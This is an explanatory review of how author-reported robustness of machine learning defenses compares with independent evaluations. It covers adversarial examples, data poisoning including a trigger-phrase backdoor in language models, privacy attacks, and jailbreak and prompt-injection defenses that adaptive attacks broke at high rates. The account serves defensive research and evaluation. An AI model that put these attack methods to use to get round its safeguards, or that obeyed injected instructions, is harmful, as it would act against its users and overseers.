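# Author-reported and independently evaluated robustness of machine learning defenses

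## What does a robustness number measure, and who measures it?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine learning systems and defenses against them. A defense is a model, training method, filter or added component meant to keep a system working correctly under attack. The people who design a defense usually attack it themselves and publish a robustness number, which measures how well the defense held up. Other researchers sometimes attack the same defense later, and they often get a much lower number because the result depends on who looked for failures and how hard they looked.

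There are two main kinds of attack on a machine learning model. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input but not the model. Road signs are the usual example. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, describes how small alterations to a stop sign have led image classifiers to label it a speed limit sign. Researchers call such an altered input an adversarial example.

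A poisoning attack happens earlier, during training, and works through the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included 250 poisoned documents. Each contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The trained models wrote normally unless a prompt contained the trigger, in which case they produced gibberish. The poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The attack failed with 100 documents. Privacy attacks instead extract information about the training data or the model.

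The arithmetic of robustness is easiest to follow for evasion attacks on image classifiers.

### What a defense claims

No defense works against every attack, so a claim of robustness needs a threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows, may change and wants. In their guide to testing defenses, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) treat the threat model as part of the defense, because without one no experiment could contradict the claim. The attacker may want the model to output any wrong label or one specific label. They advise designers to assume that the attacker knows exactly how the defense works, except perhaps for a small secret comparable to a cryptographic key.

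A threat model usually limits the size of the change an attacker may make to an input. The largest change allowed is the perturbation budget, written ε. Most commonly, the budget applies to each pixel value separately. Those values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move each one up or down by at most 8 steps, which is too little to change what the picture shows. An outsider who fools the model with a larger change has learned something useful about it but has not refuted the claim. A defense that holds within the budget may still fail on a rotated or blurred image.

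Given a threat model, robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly when an attacker may change each one within the budget. Let c(x, y) be 1 if the model gives image x its correct label y, and 0 if it does not. Then for n test images

robust accuracy = (1/n) · Σᵢ min c(xᵢ + δ, yᵢ),

where the minimum runs over every change δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, meaning that no pixel value moves by more than ε. An image scores 1 only if the model gets it right under all of the allowed changes, and a single bad one brings the score to 0. Making no change at all is also allowed, so images that the model gets wrong without any attack count against it too.

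Robustness is hard to measure because it is a minimum, the system's performance in the worst case. Ordinary accuracy is an average, and a few hundred random test images give a decent estimate of it. Attackers don't sample at random, and random trials are nearly useless for finding a worst case. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of showing it.

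### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Nobody can compute that minimum for models of realistic size. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), which describes a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, notes that the exact calculation is intractable in general and NP-hard (no efficient general method is known) even for networks with a single layer. So evaluators run an actual attack instead.

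The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random point within the budget around the original image. It then computes how a small change in each pixel would affect the model's error, moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the error, and pulls back any pixel that is now outside the budget. It repeats these three steps tens or hundreds of times. If the model now gives a wrong label, the evaluator has found an adversarial example. If the label is still right, the evaluator scores the image as robust, but the attack may have missed an adversarial example because it used the wrong step size or stopped too soon. Such misses can only raise the score, so the measured robustness is an upper bound on the true value.

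Both quantities are called "robust accuracy." *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) traces the popular use of the term to work that defined it as accuracy under a PGD attack with a fixed number of steps, and warns that the result is sensitive to how the evaluator configures the attack. A paper that reports 60% robust accuracy normally means 60% under the attacks its authors ran.

For small networks, the exact robust accuracy can be computed and compared with the result of an attack. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, rewrote classifiers of handwritten digits as systems of linear constraints with some yes-or-no variables. For each test image, a solver then either produced an adversarial example or proved that there was none. On one network, with a budget of 0.4 on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, PGD broke 39.22%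 of the test images, which would give a robust accuracy of 60.78%. The exact share of breakable images was 48.98%, so the true robust accuracy was 51.02%. PGD is a strong attack, yet it overstated robust accuracy by almost ten percentage points. On a network of the same design with a budget of 0.1, the error was only about a quarter of a point. An evaluator who has only the attack's result cannot tell whether the error is large or small.

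Mathematical proofs of robustness, called certificates, give a lower bound on the true value. For the first of those networks, the best earlier certificates guaranteed robustness on 37.51% of the images, well below 51.02%. For large models, most published numbers come from attacks instead.

### A worked example

Suppose a defense's authors test their model on 1,000 images. The model mislabels 100 images without an attack and 400 under their attack, including the original 100, so they report a robust accuracy of 60%.

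An outsider then tries a different attack under the same threat model, and the model mislabels 650 images. Of these, 370 were already among the 400 mislabeled under the authors' attack (including the 100 that needed no attack), and 280 are new. The outsider's attack alone gives a robustness of 35%. But it missed 30 of the authors' 400 images, and the model isn't robust on those either, because the authors' attack already found a version of each that it mislabels.

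| | Images mislabeled | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Authors' attack | 400 | 60% |
| Outsider's attack | 650 | 35% |
| Either attack | 680 | 32% |

The correct figure is the share of images that survive every attack, which here is 32%. Carlini and colleagues recommend this method, which takes the worst result for each image over all the attacks before averaging over images. Reporting the average for the single most damaging attack would give 35%, which overstates robustness. The robustness gap, the author-reported number minus the independently measured one, is then 28 points. The 32% is still an upper bound, because a third attack could break more images.

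Some papers instead report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the result it wants. *RobustBlack* (2024) explains that this rate and robust accuracy add up to 100% only if the model makes no mistakes when it isn't under attack. In the paper's example, the model correctly labels 900 of 1,000 images before the attack, and the attack succeeds on 300 of those 900. The attack success rate is 33%, but robust accuracy is 60%, because the model still labels 600 of the 1,000 images correctly.

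### Checking a break and checking a claim

Anyone with the model can easily verify the outsider's 280 new images by confirming that no pixel has changed by more than the budget, then running the model on them and reading off the labels. The checker doesn't have to trust the outsider or know how the images were found. If the defense makes random choices, the label may vary between runs, so the checker has to run it several times. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-evaluated thirteen published defenses and offered each defense's designers the attack code or the adversarial examples. Every group of designers acknowledged that the attacks worked except one, which had not replied.

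The authors' 60% can't be checked in the same way. Someone who reruns their attack will see the same 400 images fail, which confirms the count but doesn't show whether a better attack exists. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the designer has to show that no attack works. Without a proof, the only evidence is that people tried to break the defense and failed, and the strength of that evidence depends on how hard they tried. Who evaluates a defense therefore matters a great deal for a claim of robustness. It hardly matters for a break, because although an outsider may be as keen to break the defense as its authors are to see it survive, anyone can test whether the altered images fool the model.

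The most important effort goes into adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the particular defense. For example, a defense might pass every image through a noise-removing filter whose output changes in jumps, then classify the result. PGD relies on information about how small changes in the pixels affect the error. The jumps destroy that information, so PGD fails and the defense looks strong. An attacker who knows about the filter can reason that its output is nearly the same as its input, and so ignore the filter when working out which way to move the pixels, then put it back when testing the result. This attack can find harmful images that the filter kept PGD from finding but did not remove.

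Defense authors have largely accepted that they should run adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defenses evaluated with one rose from close to zero in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, and *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) describes the same correction now reaching defenses for language models. But an adaptive attack can still be a poor one. Tramèr and colleagues got past all thirteen of the defenses they examined, and a common weakness in the original tests was reusing an attack built for an earlier defense without rethinking it for the new one. Vassilev and colleagues also want researchers to try to break the defenses they propose, but admit that this is often difficult and slow. Most defenses are tested only by their own authors. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues counted about one paper re-evaluating old defenses for every ten proposing new ones.

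### Degrees of independence

An independent evaluation is, at minimum, a measurement by people who did not design the defense and who choose their own attacks. Evaluators can be independent to different degrees, a question software engineers worked through long before anyone attacked image classifiers. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a chapter from a 1993 review of Space Shuttle software, separates technical, managerial and financial independence and describes arrangements with full, partial or almost no independence of each kind.

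A designer can at least have someone else do the testing. A colleague who had no part in the work brings a fresh perspective, which the National Academies consider critical for catching subtle errors. But the colleague may share the designer's boss, habits and wish to see the project succeed. Using an evaluator from another employer removes much of that pressure, though the evaluator may still depend on the project for money. In one common arrangement, a separate company does the evaluation but is directed and funded by the office that also pays the developers. Full financial independence means that someone outside the project controls the evaluator's budget, so the project cannot cut it in response to unwelcome findings.

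Letting evaluators choose their own methods matters more for robustness than for most kinds of testing. An evaluator who must use the authors' attack will find the same 400 images the authors found. The *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, includes independence of method among the benefits that outside assessments may add to a company's own. The National Academies go further and would let evaluators decide what to test, which techniques to use, and which of the problems they find need action.

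Independence also includes the freedom to publish. If an evaluator who is otherwise independent needs the designer's permission to release results, unfavorable results may never be published, which makes the favorable ones hard to interpret. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes that evaluators disclose enough for readers to judge a test's quality and limits and, where feasible, for other evaluators to replicate it.

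An evaluator can be independent in one of these ways but not in others, and distance from the developers has drawbacks. The US Air Force told the National Academies' committee that the further its outside checkers were from the daily work, the longer their findings took to reach the developers. Outsiders may also lack access to the system. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, drew up requirements from 74 earlier studies and asked 128 practitioners about them. Their requirement for an independent auditor includes control of conflicts of interest, an open method, and enough access to support the auditor's conclusion.

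This matters most when somebody has to rely on the number, for instance in an assurance case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property such as safety or security. An assurance case may include a robustness number as evidence that the system will keep working under attack, and reviewers must then decide how much weight to give a number from the defense's own designers.

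## How far do reported numbers fall when outsiders test image-classifier defenses?

Most reported numbers fall by a few percentage points when outsiders test the defense, and about a quarter fall by much more. The best evidence comes from tables that list reported and independent results side by side. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran AutoAttack on defended image classifiers from 35 papers. AutoAttack applies the same four attacks in the same way to every model, so they didn't have to study a defense before attacking it.

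### Many small falls and some collapses

Forty-nine of the models are deterministic, meaning they always give the same answer for the same image. Thirty-six of these classify CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The others classify handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) or photographs in more categories (CIFAR-100 and ImageNet).

Robust accuracy was lower than the designers' figure for 48 of the 49 models. It fell by more than 10 points for 13 models, and by more than 30 points for eight of those. The median fall, calculated from the printed rows, is 3.9 points, while the mean is 10.6. The two differ so much because the models form two groups, with very few falls close to the mean. Twenty-eight models lost less than 5 points (counting the one that didn't fall), and eight lost between 5 and 10. The other 13 sit above a gap in the results and account for more than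 three quarters of all the points lost.

Eight of the CIFAR-10 models, all tested with a budget of 8/255, give an idea of the range:

| Designers of the model | Reported (%) | Re-measured (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues, 2019 | 52.81 | 52.84 | −0.03 |
| Carmon and colleagues, 2019 | 62.5 | 59.53 | 2.97 |
| Madry and colleagues, 2018 | 47.04 | 44.04 | 3.00 |
| Rice and colleagues, 2020 | 58 | 53.42 | 4.58 |
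| Pang and colleagues, 2020, with adversarial training | 55.0 | 43.48 | 11.52 |
| Pang and colleagues, 2020, without it | 31.4 | 0.00 | 31.40 |
| Zhang and Xu, 2020 | 68.7 | 36.45 | 32.25 |
| Wang and Zhang, 2019 | 66.9 | 26.93 | 39.97 |

Most of the small falls were in variants of adversarial training, the method of Madry and colleagues, which trains a model on adversarial examples made against it as it learns. But Wang and Zhang's model, trained with what they called bilateral adversarial training, lost 40 points. Two models from Pang and colleagues share a new training objective, but only one also used adversarial training. That model kept 43.48% accuracy against AutoAttack and the other kept none, so the new objective alone provided no robustness to this attack at this budget.

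The collapses distorted the top of the ranking most. Among the 25 CIFAR-10 models with this budget, the five highest reported figures were 68.7%, 66.9%, 62.5%, 60.6% and 58.6%, and four of those five models fell by more than 20 points. Someone choosing the defense with the highest reported number would have picked Zhang and Xu's, which was less robust than Madry's older model in Croce and Hein's evaluation. Seven of the models were more robust than Madry's according to their designers but less robust according to Croce and Hein. Selecting on an error-prone number tends to produce this result because the highest figures are the most likely to contain a large error.

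Even falls of a few points can change which defense looks best. Rice's team reported 58% robust accuracy, Hendrycks's 57.4% and Alayrac's 56.3%. Under AutoAttack, their defenses scored 53.42%, 54.92% and 56.03% respectively, which reverses the order.

### How far to trust the comparison

Some of the designers had measured robustness on only part of the test set, while Croce and Hein used all of it except on ImageNet. If a defense was tested on 1,000 images and classified half of them correctly under attack, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or about 1.6 points. The choice of images could therefore explain a gap of a point or two, but chance would raise about as many figures as it lowered, and 48 of 49 moved the same way.

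A second difficulty is that the outsiders retrained three of the models with the designers' code instead of getting them from public releases or the designers, and a retrained copy can be weaker than the original. Two of the three had large falls, including the largest in the study, from 64.25% to zero on MNIST. Of the other 46 models, 11 still lost more than 10 points.

Two rows in the tables also have small problems that don't affect the overall pattern. Hein helped design one of the models, so its evaluation isn't independent (its score fell by 0.36 points). For one MNIST model, the printed difference is 2.42 points, but the figures beside it differ by 1.05.

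The tables also cover randomized defenses, which make random choices each time they classify an image. Reported accuracy fell for all nine entries, by more than 10 points for seven of them and by a median of 22.6 points. The nine entries come from only three papers, and six are versions of one defense at two budgets, so they are limited evidence that randomized defenses do much worse than deterministic ones. For those six, Croce and Hein had to estimate the designers' figures from values published for other budgets.

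Several of the 35 papers contributed more than one model. In 12 papers, at least one model lost more than 10 points. That is about a third of the papers, slightly more than the quarter of deterministic models that lost as much, but still a minority. Talluri (2026) writes in *AUTO-ART*, a review of the evaluation literature, that the study found overestimates of more than 10 points "in most cases", but the study's tables don't support this.

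All these falls are minimum estimates, since a better attack could turn a small fall into a large one. Talluri mentions a later attack by Guo and colleagues that was more effective than AutoAttack against 16 of 20 defended models.

### Thirteen defenses attacked by hand

AutoAttack runs the same attacks on every defense, whereas Tramèr and colleagues tailored their attacks to each of the thirteen defenses they bypassed. They read each paper and its code, formed a hypothesis about why the designers' attack might have failed, and built a new attack based on that hypothesis.

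One of the clearest cases is an ensemble defense that Pang and colleagues published in 2019. It trains several networks together and rewards them for differing in how they rank the wrong labels, in the hope that an image altered to fool one network won't fool the rest. The designers reported 48.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.01, a little over 2.5/255. They had run PGD for only ten steps, which made Tramèr and colleagues suspect that the attack had stopped before it finished. They began with the designers' own evaluation code and changed the settings:

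| Change to the attack | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Designers' settings | 48 |
| Steps three times as large | 26 |
| 50 steps | 20 |
| 250 steps | 10 |
| Three attempts on each image | 7 |
| A different attack added | 5 |
| That attack repeated on the surviving images | 0 |

Most of the reported robustness disappeared when the outside evaluators ran the designers' own attack with larger steps and for longer. They needed a final, additional attack only for the last few percent. That attack starts from a heavily distorted image that the model already misclassifies, then moves back toward the original while keeping the label wrong.

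Accuracy for another defense, by Verma and Swami, fell from a reported 57% to under 5%, with an attack budget of about 8/255. The defense combines many classifiers, each of which makes a different yes-or-no decision about the image, and picks the category that best fits the pattern of decisions. The mathematical operations used to merge the decisions made the attack's calculations numerically unstable. Removing some of those operations and switching to a better-behaved measure of error brought accuracy below 20%. Repeated attempts aimed at each wrong category in turn then brought it under 5%.

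Even a smaller fall can erase nearly all of a defense's apparent benefit. Mixup Inference, also by a team led by Pang, blends each incoming image with other images and averages the model's answers. Its designers reported roughly 57% accuracy under their adaptive attack, but Tramèr and colleagues measured 43.9%, about 13 points lower. The same model without Mixup Inference already scored 42.5%, so the defense added about one point of robustness, not the more than 14 suggested by the original result. For most of the thirteen defenses, the new attacks reduced accuracy to that of an ordinary baseline model. Anyone judging a defense therefore needs the robust accuracy of the same model without it, measured just as carefully.

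Reported robustness can fall even when a defense's designers test it carefully. Yin and colleagues used adversarially trained detectors to reject altered images, and tested them with a purpose-built adaptive attack. The evaluators thought the designers "seemed to have done everything right" and at first expected the defense to hold. Their attacks still reduced one version's accuracy from 55% to 37% and another's from 30% to 11%. They did not expect much further decline, because the defense was simple and extra attack steps and restarts lowered accuracy by only one more point.

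The designers themselves had made this work possible, since every team had either published its code or supplied it on request.

Four of the thirteen defenses also appear in Croce and Hein's tables. For two of them, AutoAttack reduced robust accuracy less than the hand-built attacks, which broke both defenses completely.

### Earlier rounds

In 2017 two outside researchers, Carlini and Wagner, got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. A year later, they and Athalye examined the defenses that appeared at ICLR 2018, one of the main machine learning conferences. Carlini (2020) recalls in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* that the vast majority did nothing to improve robustness. They only made adversarial examples harder for standard attacks to find, and slightly modified attacks found them. Talluri puts the number of broken ICLR defenses at seven.

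Carlini and his coauthors examined defenses again in 2020. Ten of the thirteen papers now included a serious attempt to break the defense, which was some of the improvement Carlini had expected. But the defenses failed in much the same way as before, even though several of the papers had argued at length that their defenses did not have that flaw.

### One defense, measured again and again

Outside evaluations can also overstate robustness, as happened with diffusion-based purification. A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to turn noise into a picture by removing a little noise at a time. The defense adds random noise to an image and uses a diffusion model to clean it up, and then an ordinary classifier labels the result. There must be enough noise to drown out the attacker's changes, but not so much that it destroys the content of the picture.

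Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced DiffPure, the best-known version of this defense, in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. PGD and most other strong attacks need the gradient, the effect of each pixel on the model's error. Computing it through a long chain of denoising steps takes a lot of memory, so earlier teams had often used cruder attacks. The DiffPure team used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving an additional equation and needs no more memory as the chain gets longer. They used AutoAttack and averaged over 20 random runs to account for the defense's randomness. On 512 CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 8/255, they measured a robust accuracy of 70.64%. The best adversarially trained model with the same architecture and no extra training data scored 65.24%.

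A year later, Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, questioned the accuracy of the gradients from the adjoint method, which is exact in theory but in practice depends on how accurately a computer solves the equation. They replaced the long chain of denoising steps with a shorter one that removes the same amount of noise, so they could compute gradients through it directly. With these gradients, AutoAttack lowered DiffPure's accuracy to 63.60%, and PGD, a simpler attack, lowered it to 46.84%, almost 24 points below the designers' figure.

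(Lee and Kim themselves give a drop of 27.54 points. They start from 74.38%, the result of PGD with adjoint gradients, so their figure isolates the effect of changing the gradients while keeping the attack the same.)

DiffPure had beaten one adversarially trained model by about five points, but in the new tests that model scored 63.38%, more than 16 points above DiffPure. Nie and colleagues had also found that purification could make an adversarially trained classifier more robust. Lee and Kim found the reverse, with one such classifier scoring 69.03% by itself and 58.24% or less when a purifier processed its inputs first.

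Other purifiers did worse. GDMP, which steers the cleaned image toward the one it received, fell from 75.59% under the approximate attack commonly used on such defenses to 24.06%. DISCO, which cleans images without a diffusion model, fell from 47.18% to zero. DiffPure fell less on ImageNet, to 38.71% from the 40.93% its designers had reported for the same type of classifier and the same budget. However, the ImageNet attack ran for only 20 steps, compared with 200 on CIFAR-10, so it is hard to know whether the defense was stronger or the test was weaker.

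Lee and Kim stood to gain from a lower score for DiffPure, since their paper also proposes a competing purifier. The 55.82% they reported for their own method is likewise an author-reported number. Their account of DiffPure does have some outside support. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024), another team computed exact gradients through the whole process and also found that DiffPure and GDMP did worse than their designers had claimed.

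In 2025, Kassis and colleagues published DiffBreak, a set of tools for attacking purifiers. According to Talluri's summary, purification collapsed once the team computed the gradients correctly and sampled enough of the defense's randomness, even when the defense purified an image several times and took a majority vote.

DiffBreak includes an attack that makes broad, smooth changes to the picture instead of fine pixel noise, and these are hard for a denoiser to remove. *TARO* (2026), which proposes another purifier, reports that a version of DiffPure scored 0.0% under this attack. That score isn't comparable with the series that runs from 70.64% to 46.84%, because the attack limits how different the image looks and doesn't keep each pixel within 8/255. It therefore can't refute a claim about that budget, but it does count against Nie and colleagues' broader claim that DiffPure is agnostic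 to the threat model. They had tested DiffPure against several kinds of change to support that claim.

*TARO* reports that its purifier holds up much better against the same attack. Given the history of this family of defenses, I would put little weight on that result until outsiders have tried to break the purifier.

### Do evaluators pick weak targets?

Published outside tests may make defenses look worse than they are. Outsiders choose which defenses to attack and may pick the ones that look fragile, and a failed attack is rarely publishable.

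Selection can't make a particular break false. What it can distort is the estimate of how often defenses fail, and here the studies differ.

Croce and Hein come closest to a fair sample. They tested the models they could obtain from recent papers, nearly all presented at major conferences, and published every result, including the one for the model that didn't fall. Of the 35 papers, 12 had a large fall. If the papers were a random sample, the true share would be between about 21% and 51%, with 95% confidence. The sample wasn't quite random, because several designers never replied or couldn't supply a model or code. Designers who share their models may well be more careful, in which case the missing defenses would have done worse, but nobody has measured this. Two of the 13 models that lost more than 10 points came from papers that ICLR had rejected. Leaving them out makes little difference,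 since 11 of 47 models still lost that much.

Tramèr and colleagues used their judgment to select thirteen defenses. Each had to have been accepted at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, the three leading machine learning conferences, and had to illustrate a distinct idea. When two defenses rested on the same idea or seemed likely to fail in the same way, they chose only one. Carlini describes the thirteen as defenses that "looked interesting". Tramèr and colleagues report every defense they initially selected, so they didn't leave out any that withstood their attacks.

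Some of the defenses they chose do look like easy targets. They suspected from the start that an adaptive attack would beat one defense, whose designers had never tried one. They chose others because they expected them to be strong. All thirteen had also passed conference review, which weakens the objection that they were easy targets. Carlini notes that many defenses posted online have obvious flaws and never get into a conference, and that each of the three conferences had recently received between 50 and 100 submissions proposing defenses.

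All thirteen defenses in the study were broken, but they were hand-picked, so the result can't be used to estimate what share of all accepted defenses could be broken. With a random sample, one could say with 95% confidence that at least 79% were breakable, because if the share were p, the chance of breaking thirteen in a row would be p¹³, which drops below 5% once p is under about 79%. The study does show that acceptance at a leading conference and an adaptive attack by the designers are not enough to make a number reliable, since most of the thirteen papers had both.

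Selection bias is less of a concern in the 2018 study, because it took its targets from a single conference. Its result describes the defenses of that year, when far fewer designers tried to break their own work. The purification studies can't support any estimate of how often outside tests lower reported scores. Researchers attacked DiffPure because it was prominent and its score was surprisingly high, and nobody knows how many other defenses have survived unpublished attacks.

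The gap between Tramèr and colleagues' thirteen out of thirteen and Croce and Hein's thirteen out of 49 is smaller than it looks, because the two studies tested different mixes of defenses. Variants of adversarial training fill much of Croce and Hein's tables and account for most of the small falls. Tramèr and colleagues allowed only one defense per idea, which excluded almost all of these variants and left mostly new mechanisms, which tend to collapse. A reader of these studies might reasonably expect an outsider's test to lower the designers' figure by a few points for a conventional adversarially trained model. When only the designers have attacked a new mechanism, their figure gives very little indication of how much robustness will remain.

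## Does the same gap appear for poisoning, privacy and language-model defenses?

Yes, and the gap looks larger for language-model defenses. Evaluators who designed attacks for particular defenses against poisoning, privacy leaks and misuse of language models have found far less protection than earlier tests suggested. The figures are harder to compare than those for image classifiers. Croce and Hein could usually compare a designer's figure with their own for the same model and budget. Few of the evaluators discussed below could do this, and some had to measure the baseline themselves.

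### Poisoning

Data sanitization is a defense against poisoned training data that removes examples that look out of place before training begins. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested several common versions against attacks designed to evade them by placing the poisoned examples close together so that none looked unusual. Adding 3% poisoned data raised a spam filter's error rate from 3% to 24%, and a film-review classifier's from 12% to 29%.

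Those figures compare a clean model with a poisoned one. They show that sanitization failed to stop the attack, but they don't give a robustness gap, because sanitization was a general practice and no single designer had published a number to compare with.

Federated learning has a similar history. Many devices train a shared model by sending updates to a central server, which never sees their data. Some devices may be hostile, so designers proposed replacing the plain average of the updates with rules meant to tolerate bad ones, such as taking the median. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, tailored attacks to four of these rules and substantially raised the error rates of the resulting models.

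*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) lists defenses against poisoning and backdoors (hidden behaviors that a trigger switches on) among those that researchers keep breaking. The right budget for a poisoning attack has also become less clear. Koh's team measured it as a share of the training data, but Souly and colleagues found that the same 250 documents were enough for language models of very different sizes. Those documents are a tiny share of a large model's training data, so a defense that truly tolerated even 0.1% of poisoned data would withstand far more documents than this attack needs.

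Outsiders can rarely check such promises for large language models. A proper test requires training one model on poisoned data and another without it. Rando, Zhang and colleagues note in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) that a single training run can cost millions of dollars.

### Graph models

The best-designed comparison involving poisoning comes from research on graph neural networks, which classify items partly by their links to other items. A typical task is to identify a scientific paper's subject from its words and citations. The attacker adds or removes links before training (poisoning) or after it (evasion), up to a limit called the budget.

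In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (NeurIPS 2022), Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues sorted 49 published defenses into categories and chose seven to test, usually the most cited in each category. They chose before running any experiments and reported the results for all seven, so they could not have left out a defense because it withstood their attacks. Many defenses did badly with their designers' settings, so the evaluators retuned them to be as robust as possible without losing accuracy on unattacked data.

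Robustness still fell by 40% on average when the evaluators replaced a standard attack with one designed for the defense. This is a relative fall in a measure that combines accuracy over a range of budgets.

When the attacker tried to lower accuracy across the whole test set, almost half of the defenses did worse than an undefended graph network, and most of the others made little difference. One defense, SVD-GCN, simplifies the pattern of links to try to discard the attacker's changes. On one dataset, its accuracy was below 24% when the attacker could change 2% of the links. Its designers' own adaptive attack had reduced accuracy much less.

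Some of these attacks took little work. A first working attack on one defense took about half an hour, and the one on SVD-GCN took three days.

There are two problems with treating the 40% as a gap between author-reported and independently evaluated robustness. First, the evaluators ran the standard attack themselves instead of using the designers' published figures. They believe their version was slightly stronger than the usual ones, at least for attacks on the whole test set, so the drop from the published figures may have been larger. Second, three of the four evaluators had helped design Soft-Median-GDC, one of two defenses, along with GRAND, that kept some advantage in some settings. Their new attacks did lower their own earlier estimate of Soft-Median-GDC's robustness, but another team would need to confirm how much remains.

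### Privacy

Many privacy defenses try to prevent membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. If the model was trained on the records of patients with a certain disease, knowing that a person's record was included is enough to reveal their diagnosis.

Average accuracy can be a badly misleading measure of privacy. Suppose an attacker tries to tell which of 1,000 records were in the training data, and half of them were. The attacker identifies the status of ten unusual records with certainty but can only guess for the other 990, and gets about 495 of those right. Overall accuracy is about 50.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, even though the attacker knows for certain whether those ten people's records were in the training data.

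In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) tested five defenses that had no mathematical guarantee. They adapted their attacks to each defense and measured leakage for the most vulnerable records instead of the average one. Earlier evaluations had understated the leakage by about a factor of ten. They also compared the defenses with differentially private training, which adds noise to limit each record's influence on the model. None of the five could compete with a well-tuned version of this training, even one with too little noise for a meaningful formal guarantee.

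A factor of ten is a large error, but it isn't comparable to a fall in robust accuracy because it is a ratio of leakage rates for records chosen as worst cases.

For large language models, measurements of whether an attack can identify training data are themselves in doubt. Rando and colleagues explain that developers rarely disclose their training data and that the same text often appears in many near-copies. A model may be able to summarize a novel's plot after training on reviews and fan discussions but not the book. Some researchers have gathered texts they believe were not in a model's training data, but these often differ from the training data in other ways, and an attack can detect those differences instead of membership.

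### Safeguards on open-weight models

Anyone can fine-tune, or further train, a model whose weights are public, and some researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive this. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-examined two prominent attempts and found both much less durable than their designers' tests had implied. Small differences in how an evaluator ran the test could determine whether a safeguard appeared to work, so a single before-and-after figure is a poor summary.

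The claim is also more ambitious than one about altered images, because the attacker may change the model as well as the input. Rando and colleagues note that this often makes the space an evaluator must search a thousand times larger. What the safeguard should prevent is also hard to define exactly. Anyone with the weights can change them, so the question is whether the model regains a harmful ability while remaining useful.

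The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, described only limited progress in protecting open-weight models in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Developers can't repair a weakness in copies of these models that other people already hold. AISI did find early promise in removing harmful material from the training data, so that the model never learns the dangerous skill. In October 2026 it assessed this approach in open-weight protein models and found the filtering effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning.

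### Twelve language-model defenses

Defenses for language models usually address either jailbreaks or prompt injections. In a jailbreak, a user gets the model to produce something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material the model reads, such as an email, to make the model act against its user's wishes.

Nasr and colleagues tested twelve recent defenses against attackers who adapted to each one. Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero. The new rates were above 90% for most of the twelve:

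| Kind of defense | Defense | Attack success rate in the new tests |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting | above 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI | above 90% |
| | PromptGuard | above 90% |
| | Model Armor | above 90% |
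| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Check that relies on a secret | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the defense |
| | Data Sentinel | every case tested |

MetaSecAlign shows the gap most clearly. Its designers reported a 2% attack success rate on a public set of prompt injections, while the new tests reached 96% in the same simulated environment. MELON's two figures show how much the threat model matters. Its designers could have justified the lower figure by assuming that attackers knew nothing about the defense, but security researchers normally expect a stronger claim.

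The evaluators also held a contest with more than 500 participants, and human attackers succeeded in every scenario. On a subset of the defenses and scenarios, the contestants collectively succeeded every time, while an automated attack succeeded 69% of the time. Even the evaluators' automated tests can therefore overstate a defense's robustness.

For Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, the "before" figures come from the evaluators, not from results the designers published. The evaluators built the defenses themselves and ran a fixed public set of attacks, which succeeded as little as 1% of the time. This is broadly how researchers usually test such defenses. The increase from 1% to above 95% measures the difference between a fixed test and an adaptive one, both run by the same people.

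Some of the evaluators had ties to the defenses they tested. Several worked for Google DeepMind, and Model Armor is a Google product. One had helped design StruQ. If these ties had any influence, they presumably made the evaluators gentler, yet both defenses failed. The ties would matter much more if either defense had survived, because readers would then have to trust that the evaluators had tried hard enough. The team also checked every successful attack by hand to make sure it hadn't merely fooled the scoring system.

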